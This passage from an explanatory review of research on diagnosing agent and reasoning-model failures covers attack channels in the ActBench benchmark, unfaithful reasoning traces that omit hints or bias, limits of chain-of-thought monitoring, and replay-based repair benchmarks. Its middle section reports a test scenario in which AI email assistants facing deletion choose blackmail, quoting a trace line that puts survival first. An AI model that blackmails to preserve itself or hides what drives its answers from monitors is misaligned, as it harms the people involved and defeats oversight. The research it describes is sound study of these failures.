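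Word counts can also be misleading. One example given of hedging in a faulty explanation includes the words "the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" seems to belong to the student's idea, which the model is paraphrasing, and a human coder would probably notice that. The same sentence also contains "because", which is supposedly a marker of a right label.

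The type of talk move may also be a confounder. Explanations for different moves use different words, and models get some moves right more often than others, so a classifier can do fairly well by recognising the move. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each move, F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy but 0.48 for pressing for reasoning. Some of that difference could come from how often the labels for each move were right.

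The study covers only moves that a model claimed to see, because the model wrote no explanation when it saw none. The paper also cautions that it used one prompt and one subject, and that the explanations are justifications written alongside a label and may differ from the models' reasoning traces.

### A channel that carried 85 per cent of the harm

ActBench is a safety benchmark in which agents carry out office-style tasks while attackers try to make them do something unsafe. It has 300 tasks, each in a harmless and an attacked version, and 24,000 recorded runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) investigates whether harmful content is most dangerous when it reaches an agent through an online service's response, a file, the agent's memory or a tool's description.

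A program assigned a channel to 266 of the 300 tasks and left out the 34 it couldn't classify. Service responses accounted for 225 of the 266. The other three channels had only 12 to 15 tasks each, too few to analyse separately under the study's rules, so the authors merged them into a "local" group.

| | Service responses | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tasks | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
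| Attacked runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Unsafe runs | 7,810 | 1,389 |
| Share of all unsafe runs | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Unsafe share of the channel's attacked runs | 57.9% | 56.5% |

The attack was in a service response in 84.9 per cent of the unsafe outcomes, but the benchmark's designers had put it there in 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks. As the last row shows, agents were about equally likely to act unsafely whether the attack was in a service response or elsewhere. The 84.9 per cent figure therefore does not by itself give a developer good reason to start by filtering service responses.

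The two groups of tasks also differed in the kind of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack. After adjusting for both, Pakhomov and Nijkamp got an odds ratio of 1.15 for service responses, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The odds of an unsafe action could be twice as high through services, or more than a third lower. The adjustment rests on little evidence, because only one method of attack used both channels, and that method included just 12 local tasks.

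They also counted only the runs in which they could find the point where the agent first saw the harmful content. Local sources now looked more dangerous than services, with 65.8 per cent of runs unsafe compared with 58.5 per cent. However, they could find that point in 96.7 per cent of service runs but only 69.3 per cent of local ones. Only 35.4 per cent of the excluded local runs were unsafe, so leaving them out raised the local figure.

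Before looking at any outcomes, the researchers decided they needed to find the point of first exposure in at least 70 per cent of runs in each group. The local group fell 17 runs short, so they concluded that they could not answer the question with these data. Results from the harmless versions of the tasks support that decision. Agents failed 13.5 per cent of them in the service group and 8.8 per cent in the local group, so the two groups' tasks differed even without an attack.

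Perfect labels wouldn't have prevented this problem. A language model that checked 50 of the channel labels agreed with all of them, although it could see the program's answers. The analysis lacked tasks in which the same attack arrived sometimes through a service and sometimes through a file. The paper proposes a standard under which researchers would rerun agents before blaming a failure on something in the agents' history.

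### Diagnosing failures from token probabilities

A model can fail because of an unlucky attempt or because of an error it will keep making. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart without reading the text. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one. These probabilities show where the model was nearly certain and where another token was almost as likely.

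Each new attempt draws from the same probabilities, so if the model strongly prefers the wrong token at a crucial point, most further attempts will make the same mistake. The experiments therefore also included treatments that change the probabilities. One makes unlikely tokens more likely at a single point. Others blend in predictions from the version of the model before its reasoning training, which can make a different token the most likely.

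They gave small reasoning models ten attempts at each of a set of problems in maths, science and predicting what code does. From the failed attempts at each problem, they calculated three features. These roughly describe how widely the model's disagreement with its ancestor is spread over the trace, how concentrated it is in a few places, and how much room there is for a different choice at a critical point. They then sorted problems with similar features into four groups.

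Retrying succeeded on 39.6 per cent of the problems in one group and 65.1 per cent in another. A developer with a limited budget could use this difference to decide where more attempts are likely to help. Part of the difference may be due to problem difficulty, so a natural benchmark for the features would be the number of times the model had already succeeded in its ten attempts.

Choosing a treatment for each group helped less. It rescued 891 problems across all the groups, compared with 860 for retrying and 879 for the best single treatment. Part of this small lead comes from the selection method, because each group's treatment was the one that had scored best in that group.

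The features predicted the best treatment for a single problem no better than a simple baseline. Islah and colleagues say the gain from choosing treatments holds for populations of problems. They also found a weaker signal for the broad type of action a problem needs. A rule based on this signal raised the rescue rate by 12.2 per cent on problems where retrying mostly fails but another treatment does better. These problems made up 37 per cent of the failures they tested. Retrying was enough for 43 per cent, and nothing they tried worked for the remaining 20 per cent. But a developer can't know which group a new problem belongs to without trying the treatments.

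The method needs the probabilities from both the model and its ancestor, so outsiders can use it only with open-weight models. It also doesn't show what the error was. For the shop agent, a developer might infer from the features that another attempt is unlikely to help, but would still have to read the run to find out that there were two date columns.

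## Whether a reasoning trace shows what produced the answer

A coder can find a real error in a trace and still be wrong about why the answer was wrong. In the shop run, the agent already has its count of 412 when it dismisses the summary sheet on line 6. The dismissal helped produce the wrong answer if the agent would otherwise have gone back to its filter, but not if it would have answered 412 whatever it wrote about the sheet. The trace is the same in both cases, so even perfect agreement between coders would not show whether line 6 affected the answer.

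A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers test whether changing the trace's text would change the answer, and whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. A trace can do well on only one of these tests. For example, a model may follow its written steps to the answer without mentioning that a remark in the prompt influenced those steps.

### People's reports of their own thinking

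Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often misreport the causes of their behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, which may or may not be correct.

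K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. People who think aloud while solving a problem put into words what they are already attending to, which may slow their thinking but otherwise changes it little. If they explain a choice afterwards, they have to remember or infer what they were thinking, and asking them about causes encourages guessing. Ericsson and Simon also accepted that people can report little about automatic processes, even while those processes are happening.

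A reasoning trace is closer to thinking aloud, since the model writes it before the answer, while the justifications models gave for their labels of classroom talk are closer to explanations after the fact. The point about automatic processes also applies to models, because a model does a great deal of computation to produce a single token and writes none of it down.

People can solve many problems without thinking aloud, but every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. A trace can therefore be part of the calculation as well as a record of it. However, Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because they had an account of how the words come from what a person is attending to, and nothing in a model's training guarantees a similar link between its trace and its calculation. Training may reward right answers, and some developers, including DeepSeek, have also favoured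 readable text.

Models are also easier to experiment on than shoppers. With an open-weight model, a researcher can cut or rewrite the trace and let the model continue from there as many times as the budget allows.

### Cutting, replacing and corrupting the trace

Most of these tests date from 2023, when traces were much shorter. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The average trace had four sentences.

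In the truncation test, the researchers gave the model the question with none of its trace, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on, asking for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer at every cut, the text did not change it. They called reasoning "post-hoc" if the model produces it after the conclusion is already established. They scored each test by plotting how often the answer matched the one from the full trace and measuring the area above the curve. A score of 0 means no cut changed the answer.

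A second model inserted a mistake by rewriting one sentence of the original model's reasoning, and the original model then continued from there. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a TV and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2 per cent. When the second model changed the 24 to 20, the original model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent.

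| Test | Right without a trace | Right with a trace | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra questions, the trace changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On the two science tests in the table, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so an error a coder found in one of those traces would probably have had no effect on the answer. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

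The mistake score is higher than the truncation score on every test. One explanation is that a model can be misled by a sentence it did not need. Chance may also explain some of the gap, because the model regenerates the rest of the trace after an inserted mistake but not after a cut.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots to test whether the model was using the extra tokens for computation it did not write down, but accuracy did not improve. Rewording the trace also made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the wording did not carry hidden information. On most tasks, answers depended less on the trace as models became larger and more capable.

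These results come from models that are very old, but researchers still use the tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them across languages and reports that faithfulness is higher in languages with less training data. This fits the 2023 pattern, in which a model relied on its written steps most when it could not do the task well without them.

### Hints that the model uses but doesn't mention

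The stocking study worked because the researchers knew what had influenced the shoppers. Miles Turpin and colleagues used the same idea in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 of the models' explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

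Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question once without a hint and once with one pointing to a particular option, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether it acknowledged using the hint in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, after a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

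A coder who reads such a trace to explain a failure will look for the error in the text. They may find a misjudged fact and label it correctly, even though the model would have judged the fact differently without the professor's opinion. The trace omits that cause, but the steps in it may still have affected the answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint influences a model's answer when the reasoning trace doesn't mention it. They chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a small DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested option. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in that option without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of the trace, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences,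 the first three, and so on.

The model chose the hinted option more often when it received more of the old trace, although the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Some increase is unavoidable because the last few sentences of a trace often reveal the answer, but the increase began well before those sentences. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had a hint. The answer depends on the text in these traces, but a coder looking for a decisive step might not find one.

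They selected these questions because the hint had worked, but such hints failed to change the answer more than 80 per cent of the time in earlier research. However, the same study found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to offer interviews based on CVs that differed only in the candidate's name and email address. The kinds of sentence in the trace accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men, though the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight CVs. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason. A coder could read hundreds of these traces and find only remarks about experience and qualifications. They would see the bias only by comparing how often the remarks appear for each group.

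### Resampling from one sentence

Truncation gives misleading results for long traces, because a sentence can start a calculation that only pays off much later. If the researcher demands an answer straight after that sentence, it seems to have done nothing. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence of interest, have the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
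2. Remove the sentence, have the model continue 100 times from the point just before it, and record those answers too.
3. From the second group, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning, as measured by a program that compares sentences.
4. Calculate how far the two sets of answers differ.

The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution:

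importance = Σ p(answer | different sentence) × ln [p(answer | different sentence) / p(answer | original sentence)]

In the seating problem, DeepSeek-R1 first reached the correct 720, then fixed Pierre's seat and got 240. Suppose that 20 per cent of continuations that include the sentence fixing his seat end in 720, compared with 60 per cent of those that begin differently. If all wrong answers are treated as one outcome, the sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38, which would make it a good candidate for a cause of the failure. If both figures were 20 per cent, the importance would be 0, and the coder would have to look for a cause earlier in the trace or in the model's understanding of the problem.

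Bogdan and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model on ten hard maths problems, with one right and one wrong trace for each. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The expected accuracy of the continuations falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Accuracy rises sharply there, long before the model has calculated anything, but the truncation test misses this turning point.

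Bogdan and colleagues found that, across the 20 traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on average than sentences that calculated. Their average covers all calculations, most of which were presumably right and followed from an earlier plan. A wrong calculation can still decide the answer, as in the program-execution study, where correcting a single calculation removed 59 per cent of the errors.

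The method also gives a practical definition of a settled answer. Bogdan and colleagues treated the model as having converged once more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer, and left out everything after that point. Coders could use the same cut-off to separate errors that might have mattered from errors that came too late. In the CV study, resampling shows that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already decided the answer. But the sentence goes with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, so a comparison of coded failures and successes would make it look very important.

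A model may also rewrite a deleted idea a few sentences later, so deleting it only once can appear to have no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept removing the idea until it stayed away, and compared the original answers only with those from continuations where it never returned. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant discovers that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail.

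Some of these traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most coders would label as a motive. Such sentences were the easiest kind to get rid of, and removing them completely barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan to use the affair mattered more. This is good evidence that the stated motive did not drive the decision in these traces. It doesn't rule out self-preservation as an influence, because the threat of deletion was still in the prompt and could affect the decision even if the trace didn't mention it. Macar and colleagues likewise describe the result as a null finding that does not settle the question.

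They also compared ways of editing a trace. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The original passage may therefore have mattered even if a handwritten correction doesn't change the answer. Some of the larger effect could be because the model's own sentences contained more than the intended doubt, such as the start of a different plan.

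Resampling takes a lot of compute. Traces in *Thought Anchors* average about 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations per sentence, testing a whole trace takes roughly 14,400. For an agent, the researcher also has to restore the files and tools to their earlier state.

### Answers present before the trace begins

A model's internal activity can also show whether an answer was available before the first word of reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small chat models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, at the last token before the trace. Using 500 examples per task, they calculated the average difference in activations between examples that ended in "yes" and those that ended in "no". They then used this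 difference, called a probe, to predict the model's final answers to new questions.

The table gives the results for one of the models, Gemma 2 9B. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Right without a trace | Right with a trace | Probe score before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
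| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the trace helped most, which suggests that more of the reasoning for that task happens in the text. But the trace can still change a predictable answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct traces about anachronisms with misleading ones, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

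The sport task also raises a doubt about filler tests. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis made Gemma 2 9B change 52 per cent of its correct answers. But the model was right 77.8 per cent of the time when told to answer without reasoning, so some of those changes may have been caused by the odd input.

To test whether the probe had found something that influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and more often than a random change of the same size did. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence about him was plausible. In other cases, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

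A coder would label the Messi trace as containing an invented fact and would probably blame the wrong answer on that fact. Cox and colleagues think the push towards "yes" came first and the model made up a fact to fit it. If something similar happens without intervention, coders who blame failures on false premises are sometimes reversing cause and effect.

It is uncertain how often they do. The intervention continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. Cox and colleagues tried only one reasoning model, and they could predict its answers with some success but could rarely change them.

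### Reading tokens as reasoning or as behaviour

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues go further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), arguing that intermediate tokens can improve a model's answers without meaning what they appear to mean, and that a readable trace gives people unwarranted confidence in the answer. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which members of the same group trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. The models sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid search. Models trained on search steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the right steps, and sometimes better.

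This shows that intermediate text can be useful without describing a valid method. It is less clear how far the result applies to large models trained on ordinary language. In the 2023 experiments, rewording a trace preserved its benefit, which suggests that the meaning of the words plays some part. Resampling also shows that replacing a sentence with one that means something different can change the answer. Neither result proves that the model uses a sentence the way a reader would understand it.

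Other researchers treat the trace as behaviour. Sourav and Balwani labelled sentences in solutions to logic puzzles by type, without assuming that any sentence described the model's computation. The labels still helped them choose a prompt that changed how Llama3-70B worked on unsolvable puzzles. On those puzzles, the share of sentences used to look for contradictions rose from 6.6 to 11.0 per cent.

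Their results also show why the position of the text matters. On these puzzles, patterns in the full trace separated right from wrong answers fairly well in three models, scoring 0.80 to 0.91 on the same scale as the probe, even after the researchers excluded features related to the answer. When they used only the sentences before the answer, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. So the patterns help describe these failures afterwards, but they are weak evidence about what led to them.

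Safety researchers make a similar case for reading traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring them for signs of intended misbehaviour, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A monitor can be useful even if many traces leave out important influences, because a written plan to cheat is worth investigating. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

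Kambhampati's objection applies most strongly to a code such as "believed the sheet was out of date", which infers a mental state from the model's words. It applies less to "writes that the sheet is out of date and does not check", which describes something anyone can verify.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Coding can only cover the reasoning a model writes down, and models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues examined how well models reason without a trace and how much they can control what a trace contains. Models reasoned better without a trace if their base model (the version before any further training) was better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning (training by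 reward) and training on text from other models could both increase control over the trace. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect traces to become less informative as models become more intelligent.

Drawing on the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

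A result about one model's traces may therefore not hold for its successor. If a model needed ten written steps to solve a problem in 2025, its successor may write only two and do the rest internally. If those two steps contain an error, the coder has less text in which to find its source, and the answer may not depend on either step.

If a product returns only a summary of the reasoning trace, an outsider can't cut the hidden trace at a chosen sentence, insert a mistake into it or resample from the middle.

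When outsiders can see only a summary of a model's reasoning, they can still plant a hint in the prompt and measure how often the answer changes, since that requires only the prompt and the output. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summariser left it out of the summary. Editing the summary and pasting it into a new prompt doesn't test the original reasoning, because the model is then responding to a different text from the one it wrote. Only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, can test whether the answer depended on a particular sentence in the reasoning.

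## Rerunning an agent from a changed step

An outsider who can't edit a model's hidden reasoning may still be able to edit an agent's actions. Software outside the model carries out those actions, so whoever runs it can go back to an earlier step, change the action and let the agent continue from there. In the shop run, a developer could replace the filter on the order date with one on the shipping date and see whether the agent then answers 389.

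The Who&When annotators labelled each failed run with its decisive step, the earliest one where correcting a wrong action would have led to success. Rerunning the agent from the corrected step could test such a label, but the annotators only read the logs and discussed their disagreements. Language models asked to name the same steps were at first correct only 25.5 per cent of the time on one part of the dataset and 8.8 per cent on the other, according to Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

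### What agreement with a label proves

Problems with the labels may explain some of the low scores. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reread 29 of the Who&When runs and thought the label uncertain in 14, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine of the 14, the agents had started again with a new plan at least once, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 per cent of the runs with clear labels and 7 per cent of those with uncertain ones. However, the reviewers had already compared the labels with the models' answers, which may have made them quicker to doubt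 a label that the models hadn't matched.

A high score can be just as hard to interpret. Naagarajan and Streif studied τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and a program checks the final state of the database. On three sets of failed runs, always choosing the last step as the point of failure was correct 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time and beat every method they tried. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the goal was still achievable. No action had ruined these runs, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end.

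The rule does much worse where agents fail in other ways. It was right for 15 per cent of a Qwen agent's failures on the airline tasks and 12 per cent of the hand-built runs in Who&When, though the first language models tested on those runs did worse still, at 8.8 per cent. Some of the models' apparent errors came from using a different convention for which step counts as decisive. When Naagarajan and Streif told one judge model to treat the point of giving up as decisive, its accuracy on one set rose from 41 to 85 per cent.

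They then looked for decisive steps that don't depend on a convention. For each failed run, they replayed the agent's changes to the database one at a time and checked after each whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. A change was decisive if it made this impossible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11 per cent). Among failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

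All 596 failures came from one small Llama model, and the share varies widely across models and tasks. It was 36 per cent on that model's airline tasks, 2 per cent on its retail tasks, and 87 per cent for GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecoms tasks. The test also covers only the database and never restarts the agent. An agent that gave up at step 20 might have succeeded if made to continue, and the only way to find out is to let it run again.

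### Replay with a placebo

Counterfactual replay usually involves these steps:

1. Restore the files, the database and the conversation to their state just before the chosen step.
2. Replace the agent's action at that step, or change part of the history it sees.
3. Let the same agent continue several times and count the successes.
4. Go back to the same point, repeat the original action, and let the agent continue the same number of times. This is the placebo rerun.
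5. Compare the two success rates.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the difference between the rates causal repair:

causal repair = (successes after the new action / k) − (successes after the original action / k)

Here k is the number of continuations of each kind, set at five. In one test case, an agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it, but failed because the email was missing or incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro suggested sending a different email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four continuations out of five, compared with one in five when it sent the original email again, so the repair scored 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 points. If the agent had succeeded three times with the original email, the same repair would have scored 20 points.

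When Canale and Soulis reran each failed run from a random step without changing anything, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a useless diagnosis could appear to fix more than a quarter of the failures. Subtracting the placebo successes also changes how models rank. DeepSeek V4 Pro's suggestions led to the fourth-highest success rate of the 13 models tested, but it fell to ninth after the subtraction.

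Five continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 99 per cent. If the new email made no difference and five of the ten continuations succeeded, those five successes would split at least as unevenly as four to one about 21 per cent of the time. A split of five to nothing would be much more convincing, since it would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. To reliably tell a true success rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent, a researcher would need about 80 continuations of each kind.

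In the email case, each condition had only five continuations, so any of the differences could be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose step 42, one step before the email, and changed the amount of a refund. The agent never succeeded after this change but succeeded three times in five with the original refund, for a score of −60. The placebo, which changes nothing, worked better from step 42 than from step 43, perhaps because an agent restarted at step 42 writes the email again, whereas from step 43 the faulty email has already been sent. But this doesn't explain why the placebo failed all five times from step 34, which also comes before the email.

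### Thirteen models on 62 failures

Averaging over many failures cancels out much of this noise, so the benchmark is more reliable for measuring a model's overall skill than for evaluating one repair. Its tasks come from a simulated back office of an online retailer, where small models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Canale and Soulis kept failures that an agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts, and discarded any run that recovered more than once in five restarts from an early point. This left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps.

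The diagnosing model's input included the whole run and the fact that it had failed, but not the reason. The model had to name one step and one replacement action. The software deleted or shortened any free text in that action so that the model couldn't use it to send the agent instructions. Before each test, the software repeated the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checked that every response matched the original exactly.

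Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. The Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4 instead of 32.3 when run at its maximum. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74 per cent of them.

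Five of the failures were never repaired by any model. They may combine several mistakes that no single action can undo, or may have a repair that none of the models found.

Scoring by agreement would have ranked the models differently. The benchmark has no human labels, so Canale and Soulis labelled each failure with the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra picked that step in 87 per cent of the failures, which would have put it first, but it came eighth on causal repair. A model can pick the same step as most other models and still suggest an action that doesn't help.

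GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when it had to intervene at the last step of every run. It still repaired a fair number of runs, because the last step is usually the agent declaring that it has finished, and replacing that declaration with a forgotten refund or email can fix the run.

The study also tested whether models could step in during a run. A model could replace one action, just before the agent did something irreversible, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on this task than on diagnosing the same failures afterwards. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference.

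These results describe the repeated mistakes of weak agents in one simulated company, and 41 of the 62 failures came from the same model. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but in 210 attempts they found only three that recurred, and even those mostly disappeared when they restarted the runs. As agents improve, fewer of their failures may be stable enough to study this way.

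### Repairs that don't reveal the cause

In the shop run, someone could replace the agent's final answer of 412 with 389. Every continuation would succeed and every placebo would fail, so the repair would score 100 points but wouldn't show why the agent had answered 412.

Canale and Soulis give a less extreme example, in which an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can fix the run, and their scoring method counts both as right answers. They think this is right for someone who needs a correction that works, but say that a study of why agents fail also needs labels for the original cause.

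The type of repair affects how much a success reveals. Most models repaired the late-delivery case by writing a better email themselves, so success mainly confirmed that the email was at fault, which the checking program had already shown. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order at step 34 and then finish on its own. The agent succeeded three times in five, compared with none for the placebo. If that difference is real, it suggests the agent had missed a fact it needed.

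Choosing the earliest step that can be repaired can single out a step that wasn't wrong. A researcher could replace line 1 of the shop run, where the agent only restates the task, with an action that opens the summary sheet. The agent might then answer 389, which would make line 1 the earliest step whose replacement works, even though it contained no mistake. The Who&When definition rules this out by requiring the original action to be wrong, but someone still has to judge which actions were wrong, because a rerun doesn't show that.

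Small repairs help, because a large one may add information unrelated to the diagnosis. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to a step that turns a failure into a success. For the shop agent, that could mean changing only the column name in the filter.

### What other methods change and check

Other projects that rerun agents but intervene in different ways include *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and the dataset *Who&When Pro*.

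| Source | What changes | What the researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis | One action | Five continuations against five placebo reruns |
| Shah | An action, a tool's result, the history or the model | How far the failure rate shifts over repeated continuations |
| Ma and colleagues | A coordinating agent's plan or instruction | Success or progress in three continuations |
| Lin and colleagues | A repair message added at the suspected step | Whether the outcome changes, and whether this supports the diagnosis |
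| *Who&When Pro* | An error added to a successful run | Whether the run now fails |

Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the new instruction but make little or no progress. They tested 234 diagnoses across three sets of web and file tasks, and validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, mostly because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. In one case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent could only scroll one screen at a time.

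A refuted diagnosis may still be right, because a bad repair can fail even when the diagnosis is good. One refutation is convincing because the log contradicts the diagnosis, showing that the agent had already opened the file it supposedly failed to find. Some validated diagnoses may be wrong, since the main results include no reruns without an edit and some of the 49 runs might have recovered anyway.

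Lin and colleagues use the result of a rerun to revise the diagnosis. If a repair message changes the outcome, they treat the difference between the two runs as evidence about where the error was. On four benchmarks, they report locating errors more accurately than other methods using the same model. Canale and Soulis write that earlier replay methods don't report a paired placebo, while Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that Lin and colleagues ran both a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. Both accounts may be true if Lin and colleagues ran these as separate checks and not as part of every score.

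To produce failures with known causes, *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the resulting dataset to train a diagnostic model, *Who&When Pro* keeps only the cases where success turned into failure. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs in which the position and type of the error are known.

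This is much stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion, but it has two weaknesses. An agent that sometimes fails without any change will also sometimes fail after a harmless one, so keeping only the failed runs will include some failures that the change didn't cause. Inserted errors may also look different from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found signs of this in another dataset, AFTraj, whose test set has 108 inserted and 55 natural failures. A simple classifier that used only the words of one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. A high score on inserted errors may therefore partly reflect their wording.

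### When two steps share the blame

The wrong column and the dismissed warning in the shop run might both have been necessary for the failure. Shah's method for dividing the blame in such cases starts by letting the agent make a decision again from the same state, without telling it what to do, and measuring how often the run still fails.

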